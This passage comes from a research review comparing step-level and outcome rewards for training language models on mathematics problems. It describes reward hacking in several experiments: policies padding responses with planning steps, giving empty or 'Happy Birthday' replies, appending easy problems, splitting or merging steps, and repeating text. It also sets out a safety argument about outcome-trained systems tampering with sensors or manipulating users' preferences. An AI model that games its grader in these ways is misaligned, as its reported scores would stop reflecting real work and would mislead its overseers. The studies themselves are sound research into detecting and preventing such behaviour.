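| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
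| Imitation, then training with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The model rewarded for right answers solved nearly as many problems as the imitator, but more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled 6 to get 12. Because 12 is the correct answer, a reward based only on the final answer does not penalize this mistake.

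The figures for reasoning errors are rough, because annotators often disagreed about solutions with right answers. The imitator's error rate of 11.4% would be 4.8% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 18.0% if one annotator was enough. The differences among the last four rows are too small to interpret.

The ORM reduced reasoning errors almost as well as the PRM, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions matched people's step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the final-answer labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

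Only the policy in the last row learned from a grader trained on human step labels. With 96 answers to choose from, it did as well as the ORM-trained policy. When each policy gave only its most likely answer, the PRM-trained policy was wrong on 34.4% of problems and the ORM-trained policy on 31.2%. So even on familiar problems, step rewards did not make the policy more accurate than a learned outcome reward.

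Uesato and colleagues then tested their models, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model rewarded for right answers got 65.7% wrong and the imitator 67.6%. Adding reinforcement learning with the ORM lowered the imitator's error to 63.2%. With this many problems, chance can move each figure by about two points, and Uesato and colleagues saw no clear trend by type of supervision. Their detailed results omit the policy trained with the PRM, which is the most important one for judging transfer.

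Using the process reward model (PRM) to choose answers cut the imitation-trained model's error on GSM8K from 22.3% to 14.1%. On the pre-algebra problems, the PRM had no advantage over a simple majority vote, with an error of 67.7% compared with 67.6% for the vote.

The labeling also shows how people can favor one way of breaking a problem into steps. Annotators saw the dataset's reference solution while they looked for the first major mistake. Uesato and colleagues initially asked them to write a corrected step as well, but dropped the request partly because some corrections stayed too close to the reference even when the model was following a different, valid approach. Judging a step seems to leave more room for other methods than rewriting it does.

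### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and the harder MATH problems. Their labelers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, and labeling stopped at the first negative step. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

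The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions ended in a wrong answer but earned a high score from the current version of the step grader, so each of these contained at least one mistake that the grader had missed. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

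The trained grader estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. For example, three steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.34. The product also slightly favors short solutions. If every step in the bakery problem were rated 0.95, the usual three-step solution would score 0.86 and the four-step solution that counts in bags would score 0.81, although both are correct.

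Lightman and colleagues tested the graders by best-of-N selection. GPT-4 wrote N solutions to a problem, the grader picked the one it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the step grader picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. A grader trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions' final answers. The step grader's lead over both grew as N increased.

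The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so this comparison was not a fair test of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using the large step grader in place of human labelers. Graders trained on step labels still did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. The likely reason is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so knowing only that an attempt failed provides little information, while a step label also shows how much of the attempt was sound.

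The smaller experiment may also explain why DeepMind found so little difference. In that experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels worked better than outcome labels as their number grew. DeepMind had step labels for 1,560 solutions, about 2% as many as OpenAI had.

### A test on fresh exam questions

To test the graders on unfamiliar material, Lightman and colleagues collected 234 questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from AMC mathematics contests. The questions came out after GPT-4's training data was collected, so the model could not have memorized them. GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to each.

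| Exam | Questions | Step grader | Outcome grader | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step grader scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its labels covered only mathematics. The outcome grader did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. On the contest problems, which most resemble the training material, the step grader led the outcome grader by only about four points, or three to four questions. This step grader transferred better, but the exams do not isolate the effect of the labels because the two large graders were trained on different data.

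The same model wrote the test solutions and the labeled ones, so the test covers new questions and subjects but not a new style of reasoning. It also doesn't measure how training on the grader's scores would affect a policy, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left GPT-4 unchanged. Best-of-N selection doesn't change what the model writes, so it cannot reveal the narrowing that such training might cause.

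### The safety argument for supervising the process

Much of the interest in step supervision came from concerns about safety. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, argued for it on those grounds shortly before the DeepMind experiment. Ought, which was building tools for research tasks such as reviewing scientific literature, defined process-based systems as ones built on "human-understandable task decompositions", with direct supervision of the reasoning steps.

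Ought gave two main reasons to prefer such systems. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, provide no outcomes to train on. If people can break these tasks into short pieces they know how to judge, an AI can learn the pieces. Second, a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes will eventually find ways to improve the measurement without improving the thing measured, for instance by tampering with sensors.

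Uesato and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the example of an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction. The assistant could raise its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action on its merits, later changes in their preferences do not affect the reward for that action, so training does not encourage the nudging.

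OpenAI added that step supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods often make a system less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that this tax was negative, at least in mathematics, because step supervision was both safer and more effective. OpenAI cautioned that no one knows how broadly the results will generalize beyond mathematics.

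Mathematics is unusual because sound reasoning and right answers nearly always occur together. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models extremely rarely reached correct answers to MATH problems through flawed reasoning. Correct choices with flawed explanations were common when models had to say which of two responses people would prefer and explain why, at 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model. A model is much more likely to guess correctly between two responses than to guess the answer to a mathematics problem. Supervising the reasoning should therefore matter more in tasks where guessing is easier, but OpenAI's results don't show how well it would work there.

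Step rewards also don't guarantee sound reasoning. In the GSM8K experiment by Palandye and colleagues, a small model rewarded only for matching reference steps scored 0.22 on a measure of trace validity. Shifting a tenth of the reward to the final answer raised that score to 0.60 and lowered accuracy by only about three points. The model rewarded only for steps often contradicted itself, perhaps because rewarding individual steps does little to make them consistent with one another.

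### Can people approve a step they don't understand?

Ought acknowledged that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned directly from results had replaced those with hand-designed parts.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, explains why this kind of supervision could greatly limit what very capable systems can do. He considers a version in which an AI proposes one action at a time and people reward it for how good the proposal looks before anyone carries it out. Byrnes accepts that this would remove one incentive to seek power in the real world, but he argues that an AI trained this way could not act for reasons its supervisors don't understand.

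Byrnes's example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves like AlphaGo's. A reward based on expert approval would have discouraged them, as in the backgammon example. Byrnes also imagines an AI designing an airplane that proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. The question might be crucial, but a supervisor would have to know the project deeply to pick it out from a thousand similar proposals. Better audits, with help from other AI systems, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

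Ought's proposal is more flexible than a fixed list of steps. The system can choose how to divide each task, because people can supervise that choice as another subtask. This allows new ways of dividing tasks, provided that a supervisor can recognize them as good.

How far the objection applies to mathematics depends on what the supervisor has to judge. A person can often check that a line of algebra follows from the previous one without knowing why the writer wanted it. The neutral label in OpenAI's scheme covers correct steps that make no visible progress. When these steps were counted as good, the selected solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.4% when they were counted as bad. A grader can therefore select well without rewarding visible progress. In Go, a supervisor learns almost nothing about a move's quality by checking that it is legal, and so has to judge how promising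 it is.

Still, even OpenAI's labelers had to decide whether a step was "reasonable", and an unfamiliar approach may not seem so. Lightman and colleagues give one encouraging example, in which GPT-4 solved a trigonometry problem only once in a thousand attempts and the grader identified the successful solution. But they chose this example by hand, and the solution may have been rare because it was difficult, not because it divided the problem in an unusual way.

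### Step graders and the style of the solver

OpenAI's exam test used one model's solutions throughout, whereas *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained graders on the work of one 7-billion-parameter model and then used them to choose among solutions by two stronger models. On solutions from DeepSeekMath, the outcome graders' performance dropped, while the step graders still gave a gain, though a smaller one than before. On solutions from the other model, all the graders raised accuracy on MATH above the 66.2% that the model achieved alone. Step grading therefore still helped when the solver changed, though all these models wrote fairly conventional solutions.

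Unlike standard models, newer reasoning models explore at length before answering, trying an idea, noticing a problem and starting again. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading step grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, on three reasoning models and four standard mathematics models. At every step, the model wrote five continuations and the grader chose one. On three sets of mathematics problems, this improved the standard models' accuracy by up to about 75% in relative terms. It did not help the reasoning models and made some of their results up to 14% worse.

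One of the standard models had also been trained with reinforcement learning but had not learned to write long explorations, and the grader did not harm it. This suggests that the style of the text causes the problem. Dontsov and colleagues looked for the cause inside the grader and found 50 features that were much more active on text from reasoning models. Of these, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation.

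Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the grader relies on surface style when it reads such text. The features don't fully establish this, because they were selected for telling the two kinds of text apart, and formatting is an obvious difference between them. Dontsov and colleagues did not test whether removing the features changed the scores, and they studied only one grader. The study's main result, that a grader can stop being useful when the solver's style changes, does not depend on this explanation.

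The labeling rule may be part of the problem. The DeepMind and OpenAI labels both stop at the first mistake, so a solution that contains a mistake and later corrects it counts as a failure. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer, which made up 15.3% of a mathematics benchmark. Step graders were especially inaccurate on these solutions, and larger step graders did worse than smaller ones, while outcome graders improved with size. Graders trained on such labels seem to give higher scores to solutions that go straight to the answer than to ones that explore and backtrack. This favors one way of working through a problem, even if it doesn't favor any particular set of subgoals.

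According to *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, if a search uses a step grader to choose which partial solutions to extend, with enough computation it will reach unfamiliar ones that the grader wrongly scores highly. OpenAI's grader made better selections as the number of solutions to choose from rose to 1,860, but GPT-4 had written those solutions in full without guidance from the grader.

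### Outcome and step graders in fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues also compared outcome and step graders across subjects. They built each in two versions, one that outputs a score directly and one that writes a critique before its verdict. For mathematics, they trained the graders on OpenAI's human labels. For the wider comparison, they used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. A 70-billion-parameter model labeled the steps for that comparison.

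In mathematics, the step grader that scores directly beat its outcome counterpart, as OpenAI had found. Across the 14 subjects, the two performed about equally. The outcome grader that writes critiques was the best of the four graders, but its step counterpart was not competitive. The pattern was the same when the graders chose among solutions from four other models.

One cause may be that solutions in the wider set tended to be longer, and each additional step gives a step grader another chance to reject a good solution. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps and its errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution has a 60% chance of passing, and a sound thirty-step solution has a 21% chance. In the experiments, the step graders did become less accurate relative to the outcome graders as solutions grew longer.

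The labels may be another cause. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the human step labels in mathematics, the direct step grader became much less accurate. The wider comparison shows that an advantage found with careful human labels may not hold with cheaper ones. Because it changed both the subjects and the source of the labels, it doesn't show that step grading is inherently weaker outside mathematics.

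These graders had trained on all 14 subjects, so the comparison did not test whether a mathematics grader works in law. A further experiment comes closer to measuring transfer between subjects. Direct graders trained on only one subject did considerably worse in that subject than graders trained on all 14, and the drop was slightly larger for outcome graders than for step graders. Practice in other subjects seems to help, although the graders trained on all 14 also had more examples.

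### Do step scores measure the steps?

A step grader could choose correct solutions without judging the steps well, if its scores mostly predict whether the final answer is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed final results and step validity separately in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write several solutions to each problem in a mix of mathematics and programming tasks. A program checked the results, and human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, judged how valid the steps were. Wang and colleagues then scored the same solutions with two published step graders, including one trained on OpenAI's labels.

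The scores depended much more on whether the final answer was correct than on whether the steps were valid. Solutions that were sound until a late error scored about as low as thoroughly bad ones, while flawed solutions that reached the right answer by luck scored about as high as sound ones.

The low scores for late slips may be appropriate. If one bad step is meant to fail the whole solution, a grader that detects the slip should give a low total. The high scores for lucky guesses are more troubling, because catching flawed reasoning behind a right answer is one of the main reasons to use a step grader. Training a policy on such scores would do little to keep it from learning shortcuts that happen to work on the training problems.

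DeepMind had found something like the reverse when it trained a grader on outcomes and the grader's judgments tracked whether the steps were correct. The two studies used different measures and graders, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that the kind of label used in training doesn't reliably predict what a grader learns to measure.

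## Training a model against a learned step grader

Most of the DeepMind and OpenAI tests used step graders to choose among solutions that a model had already written. A grader's errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because training moves the policy towards whatever text scores well. Several groups have trained models against step graders on mathematics problems. Some of these models beat models rewarded only for right answers, but training with a step grader as the only source of reward has often produced padding, plans without solutions, or empty replies.

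### Adding up step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a step grader on OpenAI's human labels and used its scores to train three of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their method, PURE, instead finds the lowest-scoring step. That step and all the steps before it get its score, and later steps get nothing. This matches how people use step graders to select solutions, where one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

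Suppose a grader's scores run from −1 to 1. A model writes two planning steps, then a sound calculation, then a wrong one.

| Step | Score | Credit from adding scores | Credit from the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| More planning | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sound calculation | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If we ignore the comparison with other attempts, adding the scores makes planning more likely and calculation less likely, even when the calculation is sound. The lowest-score rule makes every step less likely, as an outcome reward would after a wrong answer.

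Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a real training example. Over many updates, the model learned from this pattern to plan solutions without carrying them out. One response to a trigonometry problem listed seven steps, each describing an identity to apply or a simplification to try, but never substituted any numbers.

Summing the step scores also changes which behavior earns the most reward. Five planning steps at 0.8 each total 4.0, while a complete, correct solution with scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 totals only 2.7. The model can keep raising its total by adding planning steps until it reaches the length limit, much as the agent in the room example could collect its entry bonus repeatedly.

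The lowest-score rule removes the reward for padding, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. But the response that only plans still scores higher than the correct solution, 0.8 against 0.5, because calculating always risks a low score. The rule therefore still rewards stopping early.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

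With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the wrong calculation in the table gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The rest of the training program can add scores as before.

### How PURE compares with verified answers

The experiments used about 8,000 problems from MATH and rewarded the model with the step grader's scores, a check of the final answer, or both. When both were used, the final-answer check covered only a tenth of the problems.

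When the method added up step scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, with or without the answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below the 39.5% of the untrained model. With the lowest-score rule, training was stable for more than 200 steps and gave these results:

| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME24 | AMC23 | Reported average |
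|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 |
| Step grader only | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 49.3 |
| Verified answers only | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Both | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 |

The step grader's one-point lead over verified answers is doubtful because its five listed scores average 48.3, not 49.3. Either the average or one of the scores must be a misprint. If the scores are right, the two rewards tied, which is still a good result for a method that used no answers.

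The combined reward's five-point lead also calls for caution, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a test set with only 40 questions. The model trained on both rewards solved nine more of them than the model trained on verified answers alone. On the other four sets, the two models average 46.0 and 45.3, respectively. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint saved during training, which makes the results more likely to include lucky peaks on small test sets.

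However, the combined reward also did better with the other two starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and AMC23 contributed little or nothing to those leads. Adding step scores to verified answers therefore probably helped, but by less than the headline figure.

AIME24, the 2024 edition of a selective American contest, has 30 questions and was the hardest of the five sets. For two of the three starting models, the version trained only on step scores solved fewer questions than the version trained on answers, by one question in one case and two in the other. For the third, it solved one more. These differences are too small to show that either reward is better.

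Models clearly learned faster with step scores, needing about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy of the answers-only model. Each training step takes longer because the grader has to run. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured an increase of about 10% with a 7-billion-parameter grader, while *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured an increase from 47 to 81 seconds. Even with the larger increase, 30% of the steps would take about half as long as the full answers-only training.

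These tests provide little evidence about transfer. All five sets contain mathematics problems, mostly from contests, and none was designed to require breaking problems into steps differently than in training. The results show that the gains extend to some harder problems, but not whether a step-graded model can change its approach when the usual one fails.

### Empty replies and endless repetition

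The lowest-score rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the share of right answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the step grader alone. The models had learned to reply with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

Cheng and colleagues trace this to the grader's design. It scores a step from the question and the text so far, so it cannot take into account that no solution follows. A polite remark contains no mathematical error and gets a high score, which gives the model an incentive to stop early. Verified answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent this behavior in the main combined run.

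When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores in a run with a different 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at step 365. A few very long, repetitive responses had passed the answer check, and within five updates the model learned to repeat itself. The step grader didn't give the repetition low scores because its training data contained nothing like it. The researchers tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those responses no reward, but the model switched to repeating itself in slightly different words.

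### Exploits that depend on where steps begin and end

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a grader that writes a critique of each step before giving a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. To create its training data without human labels or an answer key, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. They then used the grader to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with several versions of the reward, and the policy learned to exploit some of them.

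When the reward was only the final verdict, the policy learned to append problems it could already solve. In one example, it gave a wrong answer to a question about the length of a woman's walk, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the grader gave the response full marks. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

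Another version based 40% of the reward on the share of steps that the grader judged correct. A solution with four correct steps and one wrong one has a share of 80%. If the policy splits the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones, the share rises to 95%, although the reasoning is no better. The policy learned to write more steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later.

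When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, the policy instead began to put its entire solution into one step. Under this rule, ten correct steps earn 0.1 each, while a single correct step earns 1.

The policy can raise its reward by splitting or merging steps because it marks the step boundaries itself, with a tag, a blank line or a phrase such as "Step 4". Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with one method of calculating the average against which PURE compares each response. That method penalized responses with more steps, and the model stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps.

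Better step boundaries would not prevent the appended problems or the empty replies, because there the grader misjudges the text itself. When Rahman and colleagues left out the format rules, a grader that judged only the final answer also failed. Training went smoothly until about training step 400 and then collapsed. This grader was also a trained model rather than a check against known answers, so the collapse suggests that the danger comes partly from optimizing against any learned grader, whether or not it judges steps.

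The placement of step boundaries can affect accuracy even when a program chooses them. Ding and colleagues split solutions where the policy was most uncertain about its next word, which is often where the reasoning changes direction. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way got 64.4% of MATH test problems right, compared with 29.8% when trained with segments of equal length and 2.4% with random boundaries. They suggest that badly placed boundaries put correct and incorrect reasoning into the same segment, so any score for that segment is partly wrong.

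These exploits all differ somewhat from the failure originally feared. The 19-step and 39-step solutions to the number-base problem depend on the same observation, that b + 7 must divide 56. Training changed how finely the model divided its work into steps but left the mathematical plan much the same. The longer style suits one reward formula, and there is no reason to think it helps or hurts on problems that need another method.

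With the format rules in place, the policy trained with the critique-writing grader averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on verified answers, and scored higher on all six. With 16 attempts per problem, it also solved at least as many problems as the other policy on every set, so there was no sign that training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. However, the grader was twice the policy's size and had learned from a still larger model, so it may have passed on knowledge that an answer check cannot supply.

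For this result, the model was rewarded only for the grader's final verdict, applied equally to every word of the solution. The steps affected the reward because the grader examined them before reaching its verdict. When Rahman and colleagues used a grader that labeled each step without explaining why, the average was 44.1%, almost the same as with verified answers. The written critiques seem to have helped more than step labels alone.

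### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in 2025, made outcome rewards the standard way to train reasoning models. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
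- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps.
- A learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek considered step graders useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation. In the supplement, DeepSeek gives no measurements for these attempts and says that the failures do not prove the approach cannot work.

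The later experiments support much of this verdict. Models exploited the definition of a step in several ways, and every PURE run that used only the step grader ended in reward hacking. But "inevitably" may be too strong, because the critique-writing grader trained a policy successfully once strict format rules were in place. The later experiments used policies of at most 8 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, so they cannot show whether step graders would now be worthwhile at DeepSeek's scale.

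DeepSeek also argued that training on human-written solutions can limit a model, because people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. It expected outcome rewards to give the model more freedom to find strategies that people would not demonstrate. This argument is similar to the worry about decomposition, but it applies more directly to imitating human solutions than to grading steps.

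### Crediting only the part before the first mistake

One response to these problems is to rely on the grader for fewer decisions. Liu and colleagues use it only to find the first mistake in a solution that reached a wrong answer. Everything in a correct solution gets 1. In a failed solution, the part before the first mistake gets 0.5 and the rest gets 0. Training then subtracts the average for the group of attempts from these values.

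Suppose one of four attempts is correct and the other three are sound for the first half. The group average is (1 + 3 × 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.44. The correct attempt gets +0.56, the sound halves of the other three get +0.06, and their text from the first mistake onward gets −0.44.

This could help the model keep trying different decompositions. An unusual approach is likely to fail at first because the model has had little practice with it. Outcome rewards then discourage the whole attempt, including the choice of approach. If the opening steps still earn some credit, the model will continue to sample that approach and may eventually complete it. Liu and colleagues also prove that in an idealized tree of H reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 2ᴴ/H with outcome rewards but only in proportion to H with their method.

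Failed attempts contain usable work. In a sample of 3,000, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the steps before that mistake made up 34% of the total on average. In another test, the model failed 8 of 30 contest questions in all 32 of its attempts, but solved each of them at least once when it continued from the correct opening steps. That result is weaker than it looks, because the model got 32 new attempts from each opening, which gave it far more chances in total.

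The main comparison is more convincing. Across eight sets of mathematics problems, the method beat GRPO with outcome rewards by 1.4 to 1.9 points for all three models tested. On two years of AIME questions, it also raised the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128).

| Starting model | GRPO, pass@128 | Credit for sound openings, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.3% | 59.9% |
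| Qwen3-4B | 68.1% | 70.6% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that step feedback always narrows a model. They don't show whether the additional solutions used different approaches, since a model can also solve more problems by making fewer mistakes with a familiar method.

Even this limited use of the grader led to step inflation. The policy learned to split the text before a mistake into many small steps, so that more of it counted as sound. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by giving no credit for the last part of each sound opening, a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that this cutoff may not suit other settings and that the method still depends on numbered steps.

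### Using the grader only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* also restricts the grader, using it only when every attempt at a problem fails and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. If a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the answers alone. Every attempt failed on 46% of MATH problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training and on 42% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

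On those problems, for each step, VeriGate adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, the same rule that made PURE's training collapse. It then normalizes these totals across the group, as GRPO does with the scores of whole answers. The paper proves that adding the same amount to all the totals for a problem, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, has no effect on training. This rules out some exploits, but a grader that scores planning above calculation doesn't raise all totals equally, so the proof doesn't cover the failure that Cheng and colleagues observed.

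VeriGate's main protection seems to be that it uses the grader only on problems where every attempt has failed. Averaged over six test sets, the smaller model scored 24.8% with ordinary GRPO and 27.8% with VeriGate. Using the grader on every problem lowered the score to 21.7%. A simpler reward, which multiplied the step scores together and ignored the answers, gave only 10.0%, but it reached 26.7% when restricted to problems where every attempt had failed.

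The paper reports gains over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These are averages of relative improvements, and the absolute gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. For the larger model, a rise from two to three correct AIME questions counts as a 50% improvement. A variant of GRPO that, like GRPO itself, grades only final answers scored 26.6% with the smaller model, achieving more than half of the gain without a step grader.

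VeriGate's most informative test checks whether high step scores carry over to a different grader. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on multiplied step scores averaged 0.51 with the grader it had trained against and 0.03 with another one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Each policy got fewer than 2% of the answers right. The first policy had learned a style that one particular grader scored highly, including overused stock phrases. This learning clearly didn't transfer, but it was a way of writing rather than a way of dividing problems. VeriGate has so far been tested only on mathematics.

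### Combining step scores with the outcome

A third approach uses the grader on every problem but adjusts its scores based on the outcome. In PRPO, Ding and colleagues standardize each segment's score, then add the outcome reward minus its group average. A good step in a correct solution therefore gets the most credit, and a bad step in a wrong solution gets the least. When they left out the outcome reward, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses grew shorter until only meaningless strings remained, much like PURE's empty replies.

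On MATH, PRPO scored 64.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 72.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 61.2% and 69.8% for GRPO. Ding and colleagues also ran PURE and got 64.2% and 71.4%. With 500 test problems, PRPO's lead over PURE amounts to one problem for the smaller model and three for the larger. The more useful finding is that a second group also saw PURE do better than outcome rewards alone.

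The simplest combination, adding the average step score to the outcome reward, has worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy for all three of their models. Ding and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on MATH, where the test problems resemble the training problems, but that their larger model could then solve fewer of the harder contest problems within 128 attempts.

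| Test set | GRPO | GRPO plus average step score | PRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 69.8% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024, 128 attempts | 63.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2025, 128 attempts | 41.4% | 37.9% | 48.3% |
| AMC 2023, 128 attempts | 92.5% | 87.5% | 97.5% |

Of these experiments, the one in the middle column comes closest to the predicted pattern, with a gain on familiar problems and a loss of range on harder ones. The losses are only one to three questions per set and could be due to chance. PRPO used the same grader and declined on only one of the three contests, which suggests that how training combines the scores matters more than whether it uses a step grader.

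### Right answers without a derivation

Outcome rewards can reinforce solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, and these methods mostly don't fix that. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) had people check the work of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards, and identified six recurring types of such solutions. In one type, called a miracle step, the solution jumps to a correct result that nothing before it justifies.

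Their experiments suggest that the model often recalls such answers, sometimes from its original training text, instead of deriving them. Recall doesn't help with a problem whose answer the model has never seen, so outcome rewards that reinforce recall can also produce gains that don't transfer.

Yuan and colleagues report that unsound solutions with right answers are common, but the human feedback study discussed earlier found them extremely rare on MATH. The difference may come from the models and problems, or from how complete a derivation the graders required. If such solutions are common on a test set, comparing models by final answers alone will overstate how well outcome-trained models reason.

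VeriGate and the method of crediting sound openings cannot correct this, because both rely on the answer check whenever the answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues instead reward the reasoning in the whole solution, using a list of criteria, or rubric, for each problem. A solution that skips the derivation can lose reward even if its answer is correct. Because the rubric covers the whole solution, splitting or merging steps does not directly increase the reward.

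A rubric's wording determines whether it allows other ways of breaking a problem into steps. In the bakery problem, the criterion "finds that the baker made 48 rolls" would penalize the valid solution that counts in bags from the start. The criterion "accounts correctly for the rolls sold" would accept both solutions and still reject an unexplained jump to 3.

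## Step rewards that measure progress towards the final answer

A learned grader can overrate a step because the step looks right. Another kind of step reward measures only whether the step made a correct final answer more likely. It requires a way to check final answers and a model that can finish partial solutions, but no human labels. These rewards are closely related to potential-based shaping. In their exact form, they update a language model in the same direction, on average, as outcome rewards, so they can neither narrow nor broaden it. Several methods depart from the exact form and can change what a model learns.

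### Estimating the chance of success

A program estimates how promising a partial solution is by having a model finish it many times and counting the correct answers. Suppose 8 of 20 completions are correct from the point before a step and 14 of 20 from the point after it. The estimated chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so the step's reward is the difference, 0.3. A step that lowers the chance gets a negative reward.

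These estimates are noisy. With 20 completions at each point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, half the size of the reward. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 180 completions at each point. Many methods therefore train a grader to predict the chances.

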